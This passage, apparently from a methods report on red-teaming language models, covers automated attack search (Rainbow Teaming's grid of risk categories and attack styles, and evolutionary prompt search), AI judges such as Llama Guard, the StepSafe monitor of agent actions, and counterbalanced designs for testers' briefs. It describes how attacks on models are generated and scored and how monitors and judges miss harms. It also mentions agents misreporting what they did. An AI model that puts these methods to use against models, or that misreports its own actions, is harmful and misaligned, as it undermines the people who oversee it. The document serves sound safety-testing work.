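
Using software for both jobs could avoid many of the problems that fatigue, boredom and the wish to finish early cause among human testers and reviewers. A program can make exactly a hundred attempts at each of twelve harm categories. If every attempt starts with no memory of the earlier ones, the program tests the last category as thoroughly as the first. An AI tester that receives one category at a time also can't favour the top of a list it never sees, just as STAR's human testers couldn't.

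This is a good argument for letting a program divide up the work, but it doesn't apply to an AI tester that gets the whole brief and picks its own targets. That tester has to choose from a list, as a person would. If it works in one long session, its earlier results are also in its input when it makes the next choice.

AI testers can be repetitive, too. In one early brute-force method, a language model wrote large numbers of attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes this method as prone to mode collapse, meaning that the model keeps producing variations on a few ideas. The drafts that Feffer and colleagues published from their 2026 simulations include a small example. For one brief, they show three of the AI tester's first attempts, and two are the same request for motivation from someone feeling low, which is hardly an attack.

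### Filling a grid of harms and styles

One remedy is quality-diversity search, which looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) applied it to red-teaming in *Rainbow Teaming*, using a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for one combination, such as fraud through role play.

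In each round, the program picks a prompt from the grid at random and a different cell to improve. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category and then its style. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the target model answers it, and an AI judge compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt led to the more unsafe answer in that cell.

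After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid got unsafe answers from two small Llama models, and 98% got them from two other small models. All four models are old, so the success rates matter less here than how the method spreads its testing.

Samvelyan and colleagues have the program draw a grid cell in advance instead of letting the model that rewrites the prompts choose one, partly because that model "could otherwise neglect entire categories". The draw also favours cells whose prompts still score badly, so more effort goes to combinations that resist attack.

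However, a cell can score badly either because the target is well defended or because the classifier that provides the score is bad at recognising that kind of harm. In the second case, the search keeps using rounds on a cell where it has already succeeded.

A full grid can also overstate coverage, because the program files each prompt under the cell it was meant for without checking its subject. A prompt meant for the self-harm row might be about something else. One of the two success measures in *Rainbow Teaming* partly corrects for this by counting an attack only if the answer violates the category of the attack's row.

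The search did better than a version that rewrote each prompt only within its own cell, which suggests that an attack found in one category often helps in another. If that is also true for human testers, those assigned a single harm could miss useful attacks from other categories, a drawback that the debate about assigned briefs has mostly ignored. Sharing successful attacks across categories might avoid this.

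#### Who chooses the rows

People still choose the categories and styles, and the program follows their choices exactly. Suppose it divides 2,000 rounds evenly over ten risk categories, so each gets 200. If someone splits fraud into three categories, the grid has twelve rows, and fraud gets 500 rounds in total while every other category drops to about 167. People who divide money among headings only lean towards equal shares, because they also have opinions about where the money should go. Nothing offsets the effect of the list when a program draws rows at random, so it shows partition dependence in full. Favouring the weak cells changes these numbers, but a harm with three rows still has three chances of being picked in each draw.

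Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed, predefined categories in *Rainbow Teaming* as a limitation, but later work has often kept a preset grid. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) takes its risk categories from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and its attack styles from an extended version of the *Rainbow Teaming* list. *Rainbow Teaming* also took its risk categories from an expanded Llama Guard taxonomy, and Llama Guard scored the results. When the tester and the judge use the same taxonomy, the tester does not target harms missing from it, and the judge may not recognise those harms if they turn up by accident.

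### Searching without a grid

A search can group prompts by similarity instead of using preset categories. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) started with 50 prompts and had a language model modify and combine them, with 2,000 evaluations per run. The program sorted similar prompts into "species" and used these to choose which prompts to combine, so that one successful family wouldn't crowd out the others.

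Someone still has to decide what "similar" means, and Shelar and Desell compared two measures. One turns each prompt into a list of numbers and checks how close the lists are. The other uses a model trained on logical relations between sentences to check whether each prompt implies the other. They combined each measure with two ways of forming groups, one of which links prompts through chains of neighbours, so the prompts at opposite ends of a chain may have little in common.

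With the chain method, the choice of measure clearly affected coverage. The established groups stayed spread over the starting topics under the numerical measure, while the high-scoring prompts under the implication measure were mostly variants of a few starting topics. Both searches reached the same median score for their best prompts, so the scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

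The best prompts also became less varied in meaning in every configuration, including those that kept many species alive. Each configuration had only ten runs, and the score came from a single category of a moderation tool, so the results concern the spread of topics within one kind of search. Still, they show that removing the grid moves the human choice into a technical setting that a reader of the final report would probably never think to ask about.

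### Aiming at the gaps

Automated testers can also look for the parts of a taxonomy that nobody has covered. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *StepSafe* to train a safety monitor, a model that checks each action an AI agent is about to take and decides whether to let it continue, ask a question or stop it. They classified violations in four ways: by the rule broken (12 categories), the agent's mistake (10), the harm (10) and the source of the pressure to misbehave (8). Existing recordings of agents contained few examples of some categories, so several copies of GPT-5.6 wrote more.

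The result was 512 unsafe scenarios, each with a nearly identical safe version. Of these, 328 targeted the monitor's own errors and 184 targeted gaps in the taxonomy. Among the unsafe training examples, the share in which the agent misreported something important rose by a factor of 7.9, the share involving mistakes about the current state of the task by a factor of 3.6, and the share involving unsafe recovery from an incident by a factor of 3.2. A monitor trained with the new scenarios also did better than one trained without them.

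These multiples look large partly because the categories were originally rare. For example, if misreporting made up 0.5% of the examples before such a rise, it would still make up only about 4% afterward.

Two categories, environmental harm and violations that stem from a defective or conflicting policy, stayed essentially uncovered even though the process was meant to find gaps. One likely reason is that most of the targets came from the monitor's errors, and a monitor can't make errors on a kind of violation that is missing from its data. The AI authors also wrote scenarios for twelve areas of work, such as finance, healthcare and public services, and few of these lead naturally to ecological damage.

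Coverage looks excellent when scenarios are counted by area of work. Each area has between 24 and 74 scenarios, and the effective number of areas is 10.6 out of 12, which is more even than the contestants' 15.6 out of 21 at DEF CON. An organiser who checked only this figure would not notice that environmental harm was missing.

These are shares of training data, not of attacks on a system under test, so they don't show how an AI red team would divide its time. They do suggest that telling an AI tester to fill gaps works best where it already has a few examples to build on.

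### Changing an AI tester's instructions

The best evidence on how a brief affects AI testers comes from a review by Feffer and colleagues of 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. The review doesn't list category order among the ways that instructions vary. Instructions for people tended to name a particular field, such as medicine, while those for AI testers more often asked for harmful output in general. Many AI testers therefore have no list that could bias them, and they test whichever kinds of harm their training makes most likely to come up.

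For the simulations, the researchers used five real briefs written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each brief for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets of instructions. For each set, an AI tester wrote 100 attacks, and an automated method refined them for use against five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave valid results. An AI judge rated the answers from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

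| Area of harm | Brief names the broad area | Brief names a subdivision | Brief adds one specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Narrower briefs did worse for autonomy and physical harm, but the most specific brief did best for psychological harm. It's hard to know how much of this is due to narrowness, because the subject changes too. For example, the subdivision of autonomy harm is loss of intellectual property, so the tester goes from attacking people's control over their own decisions to attacking copyright. Each area had only one subdivision and one specific harm, and other choices might have given a different pattern.

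The physical-harm results for GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, matter most for coverage. Attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad brief and about 5% of the time with either narrower one. Feffer and colleagues think that explicitly naming a grave harm triggered the model's refusals, while broader prompts avoided them. If so, the AI tester may have picked milder harms when the broad brief let it choose. The broad brief would then have a higher success rate but worse coverage of the harms that matter most. Sorting the attacks by subject would show whether this happened.

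#### Length, examples and definitions

Attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones and 19.2% with long ones. The rate was 21.7% when the brief gave examples and 14.4% when it didn't. It was 15.1% when the brief defined the harm, compared with 18.7% when it didn't. An organiser might conclude that a brief should include examples but not definitions.

I wouldn't rely on the results for length, examples or definitions, because these came with the original briefs. The researchers assigned only the area of harm and the level of detail. Only Anthropic's and the UK institute's briefs had examples, and only Meta's and the UK institute's defined harm. For examples and definitions, the thousands of attacks therefore compare just two briefs with three others, and the briefs also differ in tone, purpose and intended reader.

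In a second set of simulations, with a stronger model as the tester, the result of this comparison depended on the analysis. The main test, which allowed for other differences between the five briefs, found no significant effect of examples (p = 0.083) or definitions (p = 0.182). Without that allowance, both effects were highly significant. The direction was the same as before, but five briefs are too few to separate the effect of an example from everything else about the brief that contains it.

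#### Comparing the brief with the model

Feffer and colleagues also estimated how much an attack's success depends on the area of harm and on the target model. A typical shift (one standard deviation) between areas of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical shift between target models. If attacks normally succeed 17% of the time, these factors would raise the rate to about 20% and 21%. On these figures, the area of harm a brief assigns affects success nearly as much as the choice of target model.

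That near-tie holds only for the five original targets, which all have openly available weights. When the researchers added a much better defended proprietary model, the standard deviation between targets grew from 0.273 to 1.742 on the log-odds scale. A difference of 1.742 divides the odds of success by about 5.7, which would lower a success rate of 17% to 3.5%. With that model included, the choice of target matters far more than the area of harm. The estimate for areas of harm is also rough because it rests on only three areas.

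#### Equal numbers of attempts can come out unequal

The design gave every combination of area and level of detail the same 2,500 attacks, but the valid results don't seem to be spread evenly. Feffer and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each success rate, and its width reveals roughly how many results there were. For a success rate p and an interval of plus or minus w,

number of results ≈ 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / w².

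For the broad physical-harm briefs, p is 0.146 and w is 0.014, which gives about 2,440 results. For the most specific physical-harm briefs, p is 0.125 and w is 0.016, which gives about 1,640. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but about a third of the attacks on the most specific physical harm appear to be missing, which is around half of all the missing results in the study.

The researchers attributed the losses to "idiosyncratic model response failures". The harm was making a lethal poison, so a model somewhere in the process may have refused to handle it. Their AI tester did refuse to write attacks when they turned on its reasoning mode. Whatever the cause, a program that makes the same number of attempts for each harm can still end up with the fewest valid results for one of the gravest, so a log should count valid results as well as attempts.

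The study gives good reason to think that the wording of a brief affects AI testers, but it can't show whether moving privacy from tenth place to first would make them spend more attempts on it. The biggest limitation is that each brief named a single target, so the testers never had to divide their effort over a list. The study also measured how often they succeeded, not what they chose to attack.

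### When the judge reads the list

An AI judge is often given the whole list. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a classifier that takes a conversation and a numbered list of harm categories, then outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows the same arrangement for a later version, whose list starts with violent crimes. Users can customise the list, so they can add, remove or reorder categories without retraining the judge.

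Inan and colleagues guarded against one kind of order effect by shuffling the category numbers between training examples and changing the correct answers to match, "to avoid format memorization". If weapons had always been category three, the model could have learned to answer "three" whenever a conversation mentioned a gun, without checking the list, even if a user's own list had privacy third.

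Newer models use similar methods. *GLiGuard* (2026) shuffles the labels at every training step and drops each one with a probability of 15%. With a list of twelve labels, the classifier would receive all twelve only about 14% of the time (0.85¹²). Outside safety, the *xLAM* (2024) models, which choose between software tools, were also trained on shuffled tool lists so that they wouldn't depend on a particular order.

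These precautions suggest that developers expect models to learn to rely on the order of a list unless training prevents it. They don't show how large the effect would be without shuffling, or how much of it remains afterwards. A model that has learned to read the whole list might still give more weight to the first few entries.

#### Harms that the judge doesn't count

Leaving a category out should affect an AI judge more predictably than moving it. When Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard, they sometimes removed every violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the classifier would apply only the policy it was given. This is sensible for a company that allows some kinds of content and forbids others, but it is risky in red-teaming because Llama Guard is trained to ignore problems missing from the list. Students who saw an incomplete fault tree at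 least put some of the missing problems under "other".

The original list had six categories, none of which covers privacy: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm, and criminal planning. If a chatbot gave out a pensioner's home address and did nothing else wrong, a judge using this list should call the conversation safe. An organiser who adds privacy to the testers' brief but forgets to add it to the judge's list could get a success rate close to zero for privacy attacks.

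The judge's training data can also be lopsided. Inan and colleagues took their prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and their own red team sorted these into categories. Of the 6,769 prompts that fell into a harm category, 3,915 were about criminal planning and only 89 about suicide and self-harm. The effective number of categories is 2.4 out of 6. Some of the imbalance arises because criminal planning includes crimes that fit no other category, but some probably comes from the crowdworkers' preference for obvious crimes. Their choices under an open brief may thus have influenced what Llama Guard, a widely used judge, is good at recognising. *Rainbow Teaming* used Llama Guard's scores to decide which cells needed more work, so those choices could also have affected what a later AI tester focused on.

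#### Checking a judge for order effects

When a judge compares two answers, the usual remedy for order effects is to repeat the comparison with the answers swapped. Samvelyan and colleagues had their judge do this several times for each pair and took a majority vote. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally unsafe answers 60% of the time. If the new attack's answer always came first, it would win 60% of these ties, and the search would keep replacing prompts in the grid with others that were no better. Putting each answer first half the time gives both an even chance of winning.

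A list of twelve categories has too many possible orders to try them all, but an organiser can avoid using a list. Inan and colleagues describe running the classifier once per category, with only that category in its instructions, so no category can gain from its position. This takes twelve runs per conversation, and false alarms add up over the twelve answers, as they do when a human reviewer answers twelve separate yes-or-no questions.

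An organiser who prefers the single list can measure the effect of its order by giving the AI judge the same conversations again with the list rearranged. This works because a model can start each run without the memory of earlier answers that a person would have. The organiser should also repeat the original order, because some judges' verdicts vary from run to run. If 5% of the privacy verdicts change when the order changes, and 4% change when it doesn't, the order has had little effect.

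A general check of the judge's accuracy wouldn't be enough to detect an effect of category order. On 100 pairs of prompts and answers, Samvelyan and colleagues found that people agreed with each other 83% of the time, and nearly as often with GPT-4 (81%) and Llama Guard (78%). These figures would hardly change if the judge missed a few more privacy breaches when privacy came last in the list.

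## Rotation and randomization designs for red-team briefs

If the order of a brief does skew testing, an easy remedy is to give different testers different orders. Weidinger and colleagues had software draw a harm for every conversation, but an organiser can let testers choose the harm and vary only the order in which the harms are listed. Counterbalancing varies the order so that each item appears equally often in each position. Counterbalancing methods differ in what they balance and how many testers they need.

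### From a shuffle to a Williams square

The simplest approach is to shuffle the list separately for each tester, but this balances positions only on average. Twelve categories can appear in about 479 million orders, so 60 testers will see a tiny and uneven sample of them. Each category will come first for five testers on average, but usually at least one will come first for two or fewer. In about 6% of exercises of this size, some category will never come first.

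A Latin square removes this unevenness. It is a grid in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column. With four categories, the testers could get the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so that each category appears once in each position.

That square is flawed because B comes straight after A in every row except the one that starts with B. Suppose A is graphic violence and B is hate speech. If an hour of violence makes testers numb or keen to stop, it will mostly be the hate speech results that suffer. Trial statisticians call this a carryover effect, which *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* defines as the lingering effect of one treatment on the response measured in the next period.

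Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to balance what comes before what as well as position. With an even number of items, the design needs as many orders as there are items. With an odd number, it needs twice as many. Here is a Williams square for four categories:

| Tester | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
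| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

A comes immediately before B for tester 1, D for tester 2 and C for tester 4. Each of the other categories also comes immediately before every other category exactly once.

For an even number of categories, numbered 1 to n, the first row of such a square can be a zigzag: 1, 2, n, 3, n − 1, 4 and so on. Each later row adds 1 to every number in the row above, with n going back to 1. For twelve categories, the first row is 1, 2, 12, 3, 11, 4, 10, 5, 9, 6, 8, 7. Sixty testers can use five copies of the twelve-row square.

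An arbitrary Latin square from a textbook may not have this extra balance. Only six of the 24 possible squares for four treatments are Williams squares, according to *Bayesian Crossover Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2016).

The organiser should also hand out the rows at random, because assigning them by sign-up time would give the keenest testers the same few orders. In the protocol for *IMI2-PainCare-BioPain-RCT3*, a trial of three drugs and a placebo, participants join in blocks of four. For each block, the trial shuffles the four rows of a Williams square and gives each participant one. A red team could do the same in blocks of twelve.

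Audits, like red-teaming, look for shortcomings, and audit organisers already rotate the order of what is checked. In one version of *A multi-dimensional incomplete stepped-wedge trial design*, 18 facilities each audit themselves against six standards over about a year. Three balanced Latin squares set the order to avoid order effects.

A Williams square balances only which category comes immediately before each one. Williams also found designs that balance all the earlier categories, but only when the number of items is a prime or a power of a prime, and eleven categories would need 110 orders. Finding the best order, rather than cancelling the effects of order, requires a different kind of design. Voelkel (2017) notes in *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* that Williams did not intend his squares for that purpose. The paper gives sets of 24 orders that can be used instead for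 five or six items.

Testers who quit early can also unbalance the design. If people quit when they reach a category they find upsetting, the categories after it get fewer testers. This doesn't happen if every tester stops after six of the twelve categories, because each category still gets the same number of testers. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024) describes designs, published in 2019, that keep every comparison possible whatever the pattern of drop-out, as long as everyone finishes the first two periods.

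Most importantly, a Latin square balances the order of testing only if testers work through the risk categories in the order listed. If the brief lets them jump around, the square balances the order in which they read the categories, but not which category they tested just before each one.

### Sixty testers and twelve categories

The benefit of rotation depends on how steeply effort falls down the page, which nobody has measured for red-teaming. The figures here rest on an assumption. Suppose 60 testers make ten attempts each over twelve categories, and effort falls by 20% with each step down the list, whichever category is there. The number of attempts at position k is

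attempts = 600 × 0.8ᵏ⁻¹ / (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹¹) = 600 × 0.8ᵏ⁻¹ / 4.656.

With a fixed order, the first category gets about 129 attempts and the last about 11. If the organiser rotates the list so that each category appears in each position for five testers, every category gets 50 attempts.

Now suppose that each category contains a failure that appears in 2% of attempts. The chance that n attempts all miss it is 0.98ⁿ.

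| | Attempts | Chance of missing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, first category | 129 | 7% |
| Fixed order, last category | 11 | 80% |
| Rotation, any category | 50 | 36% |

Rotation makes testers much more likely to find the failure in the last category and considerably less likely to find the one in the first. Across all twelve categories, they would find 7.6 of the twelve failures on average, compared with 6.6 under the fixed order. The hundredth attempt on a category is less likely than the twelfth to be the first to find its failure, so moving attempts from the top of the list to the bottom finds more failures than it misses. An organiser who is sure that the first category matters far more than the rest may still prefer the fixed order.

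Rotation's advantage shrinks if effort falls more gently. If it falls by 5% per position, the fixed order gives 65 attempts to the first category and 37 to the last, and the chance of missing the failure in the last category is 47% instead of 80%. With rotation, that chance is still 36%. The example treats all attempts as equally good, although tired testers' last attempts may be lazy.

#### Is a square better than a shuffle?

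Using a square instead of separate random shuffles hardly matters for a team of 60. If each tester in the example got a separate shuffle, a category's total would typically be within about 5 attempts of the 50 that a square guarantees. With twelve testers, it would typically be within about 2 attempts of the guaranteed 10, a much larger share of the total.

An experiment with AI judges supports the same conclusion. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three commercial models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. The preceding verdict affected the next one, with Gemini 2.5 Flash accepting 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

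Li and Ding then simulated a judge choosing the best of six items, and compared random shuffles with Williams squares. When they based the simulation on Claude Haiku 4.5, which treated the first item in a batch differently from the rest, the squares raised the share of correct choices by 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 percentage points with 6, 12 and 18 batches. When they based it on Gemini, for which position mattered little, the squares didn't help. They also helped little or not at all when the analysis adjusted for position. These are simulations of AI judges, but the reasons for the results are statistical and should hold for human testers too. Squares help small groups most, and only if there is a position effect to cancel. A square takes no more effort than a shuffle, so a small team might as well use one.

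Neither kind of rotation prevents an organiser from summarising the results poorly. Li and Ding simulated two groups of items with the same average quality, one much more varied than the other. As the number of batches rose from 30 to 150, a test based on simple average acceptance rates went from wrongly detecting a difference 18% of the time to 55%. However, they define quality on the log-odds scale. An organiser who only wants to know what share of attempts succeeded under each heading would not be wrong to use a simple average of rates.

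### Rotating headings as well as items

Many briefs group their categories under headings, and shuffling only one level leaves part of the order fixed. Suppose a brief has three headings with four categories each. If the organiser shuffles only the categories within each heading, the third heading still comes last for everyone. If the organiser shuffles only the headings, the fourth category under each still comes after the other three.

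Rotating both the headings and the categories under them takes 24 versions of the brief, because the three headings have six possible orders and a Williams square gives four orders for the categories under each. Over the 24 versions, each category appears twice in each of the twelve places. The number of testers should then be a multiple of 24, so a group of 60 would have to become 48 or 72.

*Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* reports a language experiment with a similar problem. Each participant rated 372 sentences in six blocks. The researchers balanced the transitions between four experimental conditions and between six types of filler sentence, and every type appeared equally often in every block. Their scheme also needed participants in multiples of 24, but it balanced more than a brief would need to.

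Full rotation still leaves a small skew when headings differ in size. Suppose the twelve categories are split among headings of two, four and six. A category under the smallest heading is at the top in one version out of six, while a category under the largest is at the top in only one out of eighteen. If effort falls by 20% per position, as in the earlier example, each category gets about 56 attempts under the heading of two, 51 under the heading of four and 47 under the heading of six. Shuffling all twelve categories together would remove this difference, but it would also remove the headings and make anyone who works down the page jump between unrelated subjects.

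### Giving each tester part of the list

A tester who gets only three categories can't run out of energy before the eleventh. Balanced incomplete block designs share out a list in this way, so that every category gets the same number of testers and every pair of categories meets equally often. Seven categories, for example, can go to seven testers three at a time:

| Tester | First | Second | Third |
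|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D |
| 2 | B | C | E |
| 3 | C | D | F |
| 4 | D | E | G |
| 5 | E | F | A |
| 6 | F | G | B |
| 7 | G | A | C |

Each category has three testers, and each pair of categories shares exactly one tester. In the order shown, each category also comes first once, second once and third once.

The pairing matters because testers differ in skill. If the three strongest testers happened to get privacy and the three weakest got hate speech, the chatbot would look worse at privacy than it is. When every pair of categories shares a tester, the organiser can compare any two using someone who tried both. One tester per comparison is weak evidence, though, so the organiser needs to run several copies of the design with different testers.

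The same idea works for a longer list. An organiser can assign thirteen items to thirteen testers so that each tester gets four items and each pair of items goes to exactly one tester. With twelve harms, the thirteenth item could be an open search for harms that aren't on the list. Repeating the design four times takes 52 testers. If each tester makes ten attempts, shared evenly across their four items, every harm gets 40 attempts, as does the open search.

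Survey designers use a related approach, the split questionnaire, when they have too many questions for one sitting. Everyone answers a core set, and each person also gets some of the rest. A red team could assign its three gravest harms to all 60 testers as the core set and divide the other nine into groups of three. Twelve groups are enough for every pair of the nine to appear together once, and assigning each group to five testers uses all 60. If testers divide their attempts evenly over their six categories, each core harm gets 100 attempts and each of the others about 33. The chance of missing a failure that occurs in 2% of attempts is then 13% for a core harm and 51% for each of the others. This design gives the gravest harms more attempts without relying on testers to favour the categories listed first.

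If each tester gets a short list, the only one who knows medicine may not get the medical category. Testers may also treat their three categories as the whole job, as the Chinese team did with its assigned keywords. The brief should therefore say that colleagues have the other categories and that failures outside the list still count.

### Quotas, open time and moving effort

Rotation doesn't increase the number of attempts. To have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs in 2% of attempts, testers need 149 attempts in that category, or 1,788 across all twelve categories. A team with 600 attempts will miss many such failures, however carefully it divides those attempts among the categories.

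Rotation also cannot add missing categories to the list or correct how the list is divided. An organiser has to settle the categories before rotating them, and use other tools for the problems rotation cannot fix.

A minimum quota, such as at least 30 attempts per category, protects neglected categories even if the order stays fixed, and it is easy to check. But a tester who needs three more attempts on election misinformation at the end of a session can meet the quota by pasting in one prompt three times with small changes. A quota of minutes per category has the same weakness. Asking for three different approaches is harder to satisfy with filler, but somebody has to judge what counts as different.

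Reserved open time means keeping part of the session for whatever testers want to try. If the team in the example keeps a fifth of its attempts for this, each category drops from 50 attempts to 40, and the chance of missing its failure rises from 36% to 45%. Over twelve categories, the team would miss about one more listed failure on average. Open time is worth having if the 120 open attempts find at least one failure of similar importance that testing from the list would have missed.

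Moving effort as results arrive can do better than an even split. Suppose testers first make 30 attempts in every category, and the organiser then gives the other 240 to the categories where nobody has found a failure yet. On average, the chance of missing a category's failure falls to about 27%. The table compares these plans, using the assumptions of the earlier example:

| Plan for 600 attempts | Attempts per category | Average chance of missing a 2% failure |
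|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 11 to 129 | 45% |
| Fixed order with a minimum of 30 | 30 to 114 | 41% |
| Rotation | 50 | 36% |
| Rotation, with a fifth kept for open search | 40 | 45% |
| 30 each, then the rest where no failure has appeared | 30 or more | 27% |

On these figures, a team that switches from a fixed order to rotation can use a fifth of its attempts for open search and still do as well on the listed harms as before. This depends heavily on the assumed 20% fall in effort. If effort falls more gently, rotation saves fewer attempts, and the findings from open search have to justify more of the attempts it uses.

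The last plan looks best partly because every category in the example contains exactly one failure, and testers know at once when they have found it. In a real exercise, some categories may be safe, and testers following the rule would keep returning to them. They would also keep returning to any category where the judge can't recognise a success, a problem that automated searches share. An organiser could limit the wasted effort by capping the attempts on any one category.

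Testers and organisers often move effort the opposite way, towards categories that have already produced failures. This helps them judge how serious a known weakness is, but it narrows coverage. Either way, the final counts depend on the early results, so a fair comparison between categories should use only the first stage, when effort is split evenly.

Organisers also change the rewards partway through. At DEF CON in 2024, the judges raised the main bounty tenfold after half a day of reports, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. Such a change may be a sensible response to the submissions, but it alters what testers do afterwards, so anyone who analyses the log by position needs to know when it happened.

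### Paying testers for novelty

An organiser could pay testers more for finding something new instead of telling them where to look. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025), an unfinished draft, reported two experiments on this from April and July 2025. The newer version, also written with Rehse and Valet, is a chapter in Walter's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026).

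In the two experiments, 521 and 554 people recruited online tried to get harassing replies from Mistral-7B, an old model with loose safeguards. Each person had three chats. Software gave every reply a harassment score from 0 to 1 and a novelty score based on how much its meaning differed from that of the most similar earlier reply in the same group. The control group saw only the harassment score and earned a bonus based on it. The other group saw both scores and earned a bonus based on their product, so repeating someone else's discovery paid little.

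The researchers expected novelty pay to raise the product of the two scores. It fell instead:

| Average score | April, paid for harassment | April, paid for both | July, paid for harassment | July, paid for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

People whose pay depended on novelty elicited less harassment, and their replies were hardly more novel. The drop in harassment is clear in both experiments (two-sided p = 0.005 and 0.016). The drop in the combined score is less certain than Walter suggests. The researchers had predicted a rise, so a two-sided test is appropriate, and it gives p = 0.050 in April and 0.074 in July.

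Lower pay doesn't seem to explain the result. In April, multiplying by a number below 1 meant novelty pay could never exceed the control group's pay for the same harassment score. People in that group also sent slightly fewer messages per chat (8.5, compared with 9.3). For July, the researchers rescaled novelty to run from 1 to 2, so novelty pay was never lower. The two groups then sent about the same number of messages, but the combined score was still lower with novelty pay.

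The change of scale also weakened the reward for novelty. In April, raising a reply's novelty from 0.35 to 0.40 increased the bonus by 14%. If the July scale added 1 to each novelty score, the same improvement increased the bonus by less than 4%. The July experiment is therefore a good check on the effect of pay levels, but a weaker test of whether people respond to a strong reward for novelty.

Walter thinks that pursuing two goals at once overloaded people. Both groups used broadly similar tactics, but the same tactic usually elicited less harassment when used by people whose pay depended on novelty. The score may also have been a poor guide, because people could see from it that their last reply was unoriginal, but not which areas others hadn't tried.

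Novelty pay looks better when the analysis drops harmless replies. Among replies with a harassment score of at least 0.1, the April group with novelty pay had the higher combined score, 0.197 compared with 0.172. In July, there was no difference at that threshold, but there was one at 0.75. Walter concludes that organisers should set a minimum level of harm before they reward novelty. The recommendation is sensible, but these figures only weakly support it. Novelty pay produced more replies with almost no harassment, and the filter removes many of these failures before the groups are compared. In a fair test, organisers would tell testers the minimum in advance and count all their attempts.

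The thesis also finds that people relied on tactics that worked poorly. Hate speech appeared in 37% to 48% of chats, but chats that used it averaged much lower harassment scores than those in which people asked for more examples or nastier versions. Part of that gap may reflect reverse causation, since people are more likely to ask for a nastier version once the model has said something nasty. The better-paid half of participants produced nearly all of the combined score, but this result is partly circular because bonuses depended on the same scores.

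In their 2025 draft, Rehse and colleagues also found that novelty pay produced more of the combined score per euro in April but less in July. April's saving arose partly because the formula paid the novelty-pay group less for the same harassment.

None of this tests coverage of harm categories, because everyone was looking for harassment and novelty meant new wording or a new subject, not a new kind of harm. The Gray Swan contest paid nothing for repeating a success on the same model, which suggests that people can follow a simpler rule about repetition, though its contestants were more committed and had a month.

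The most useful lesson for briefs is Walter's advice to separate the goals in time. Testers could explore widely at first, then try to cause harm in the areas that looked promising. He also suggests showing them where nobody has looked yet. A rota does this most plainly by assigning each tester's next category, which leaves the tester only one thing to optimise.

### A trial of category order

Any organiser who rotates a list has most of what they need to measure whether order matters. A proper trial would also need random assignment, a good log and an analysis plan.

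Software assigns each tester one row of a twelve-category Williams square, shuffling the rows within each block of twelve testers. Everyone gets the same model, definitions, pay and time limit, and may test the categories in any order or skip some. The brief must not include an instruction to cover every category, because the trial measures what testers choose to test. All twelve category names should fit on one screen, so that the effect of scrolling isn't confused with the effect of position.

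Each tester sees only one order. A crossover trial, in which the same people try several conditions, would let each tester serve as their own control. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) examines when this design is still more powerful despite carryover from earlier conditions. Here carryover would be severe, because testers would remember the first brief. The gain would also be small, since every tester already provides results for twelve categories, each in a different position.

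The main outcomes are the minutes and the number of attempts each tester spends on each category. Annotators who don't know which order a tester saw should sort the attempts by subject, since a tester may open the privacy category and then write about something else. The log should also record which category each tester opened first.

**Analysis.** A count model can separate the effect of position from the appeal of each category and the energy of each tester:

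log(expected attempts) = tester + category + b × position.

The tester term accounts for some people making thirty attempts and others five, and the category term accounts for some harms drawing more effort wherever they appear. With these differences removed, b is the effect of moving one place down the list. It is zero if order doesn't matter and the natural logarithm of 0.8, or −0.22, if effort falls by 20% per place.

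Attempts come in bursts because a tester who starts on a category often makes several in a row. A Poisson model treats attempts as independent, so it would understate the uncertainty. A negative binomial model is a better choice because it allows for the extra variation. The organiser can also check the result without modelling the counts, by using software to randomly reassign the orders among the testers thousands of times, recalculate b each time, and report how often it is at least as large as the real value.

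The straight-line term could miss an effect that exists only at the top of the list. Li and Ding's model for AI judges has separate terms for the first item in a batch and for the previous verdict. The trial could add one term for being first and another for the category printed just above. The organiser should choose the main test before seeing the data, because each extra term adds another chance of finding an effect by luck.

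**Sample size.** A rough estimate can use a simpler measure, the share of each tester's attempts that go to the top six places. Because the orders rotate, this should average 50% if position has no effect. The number of testers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

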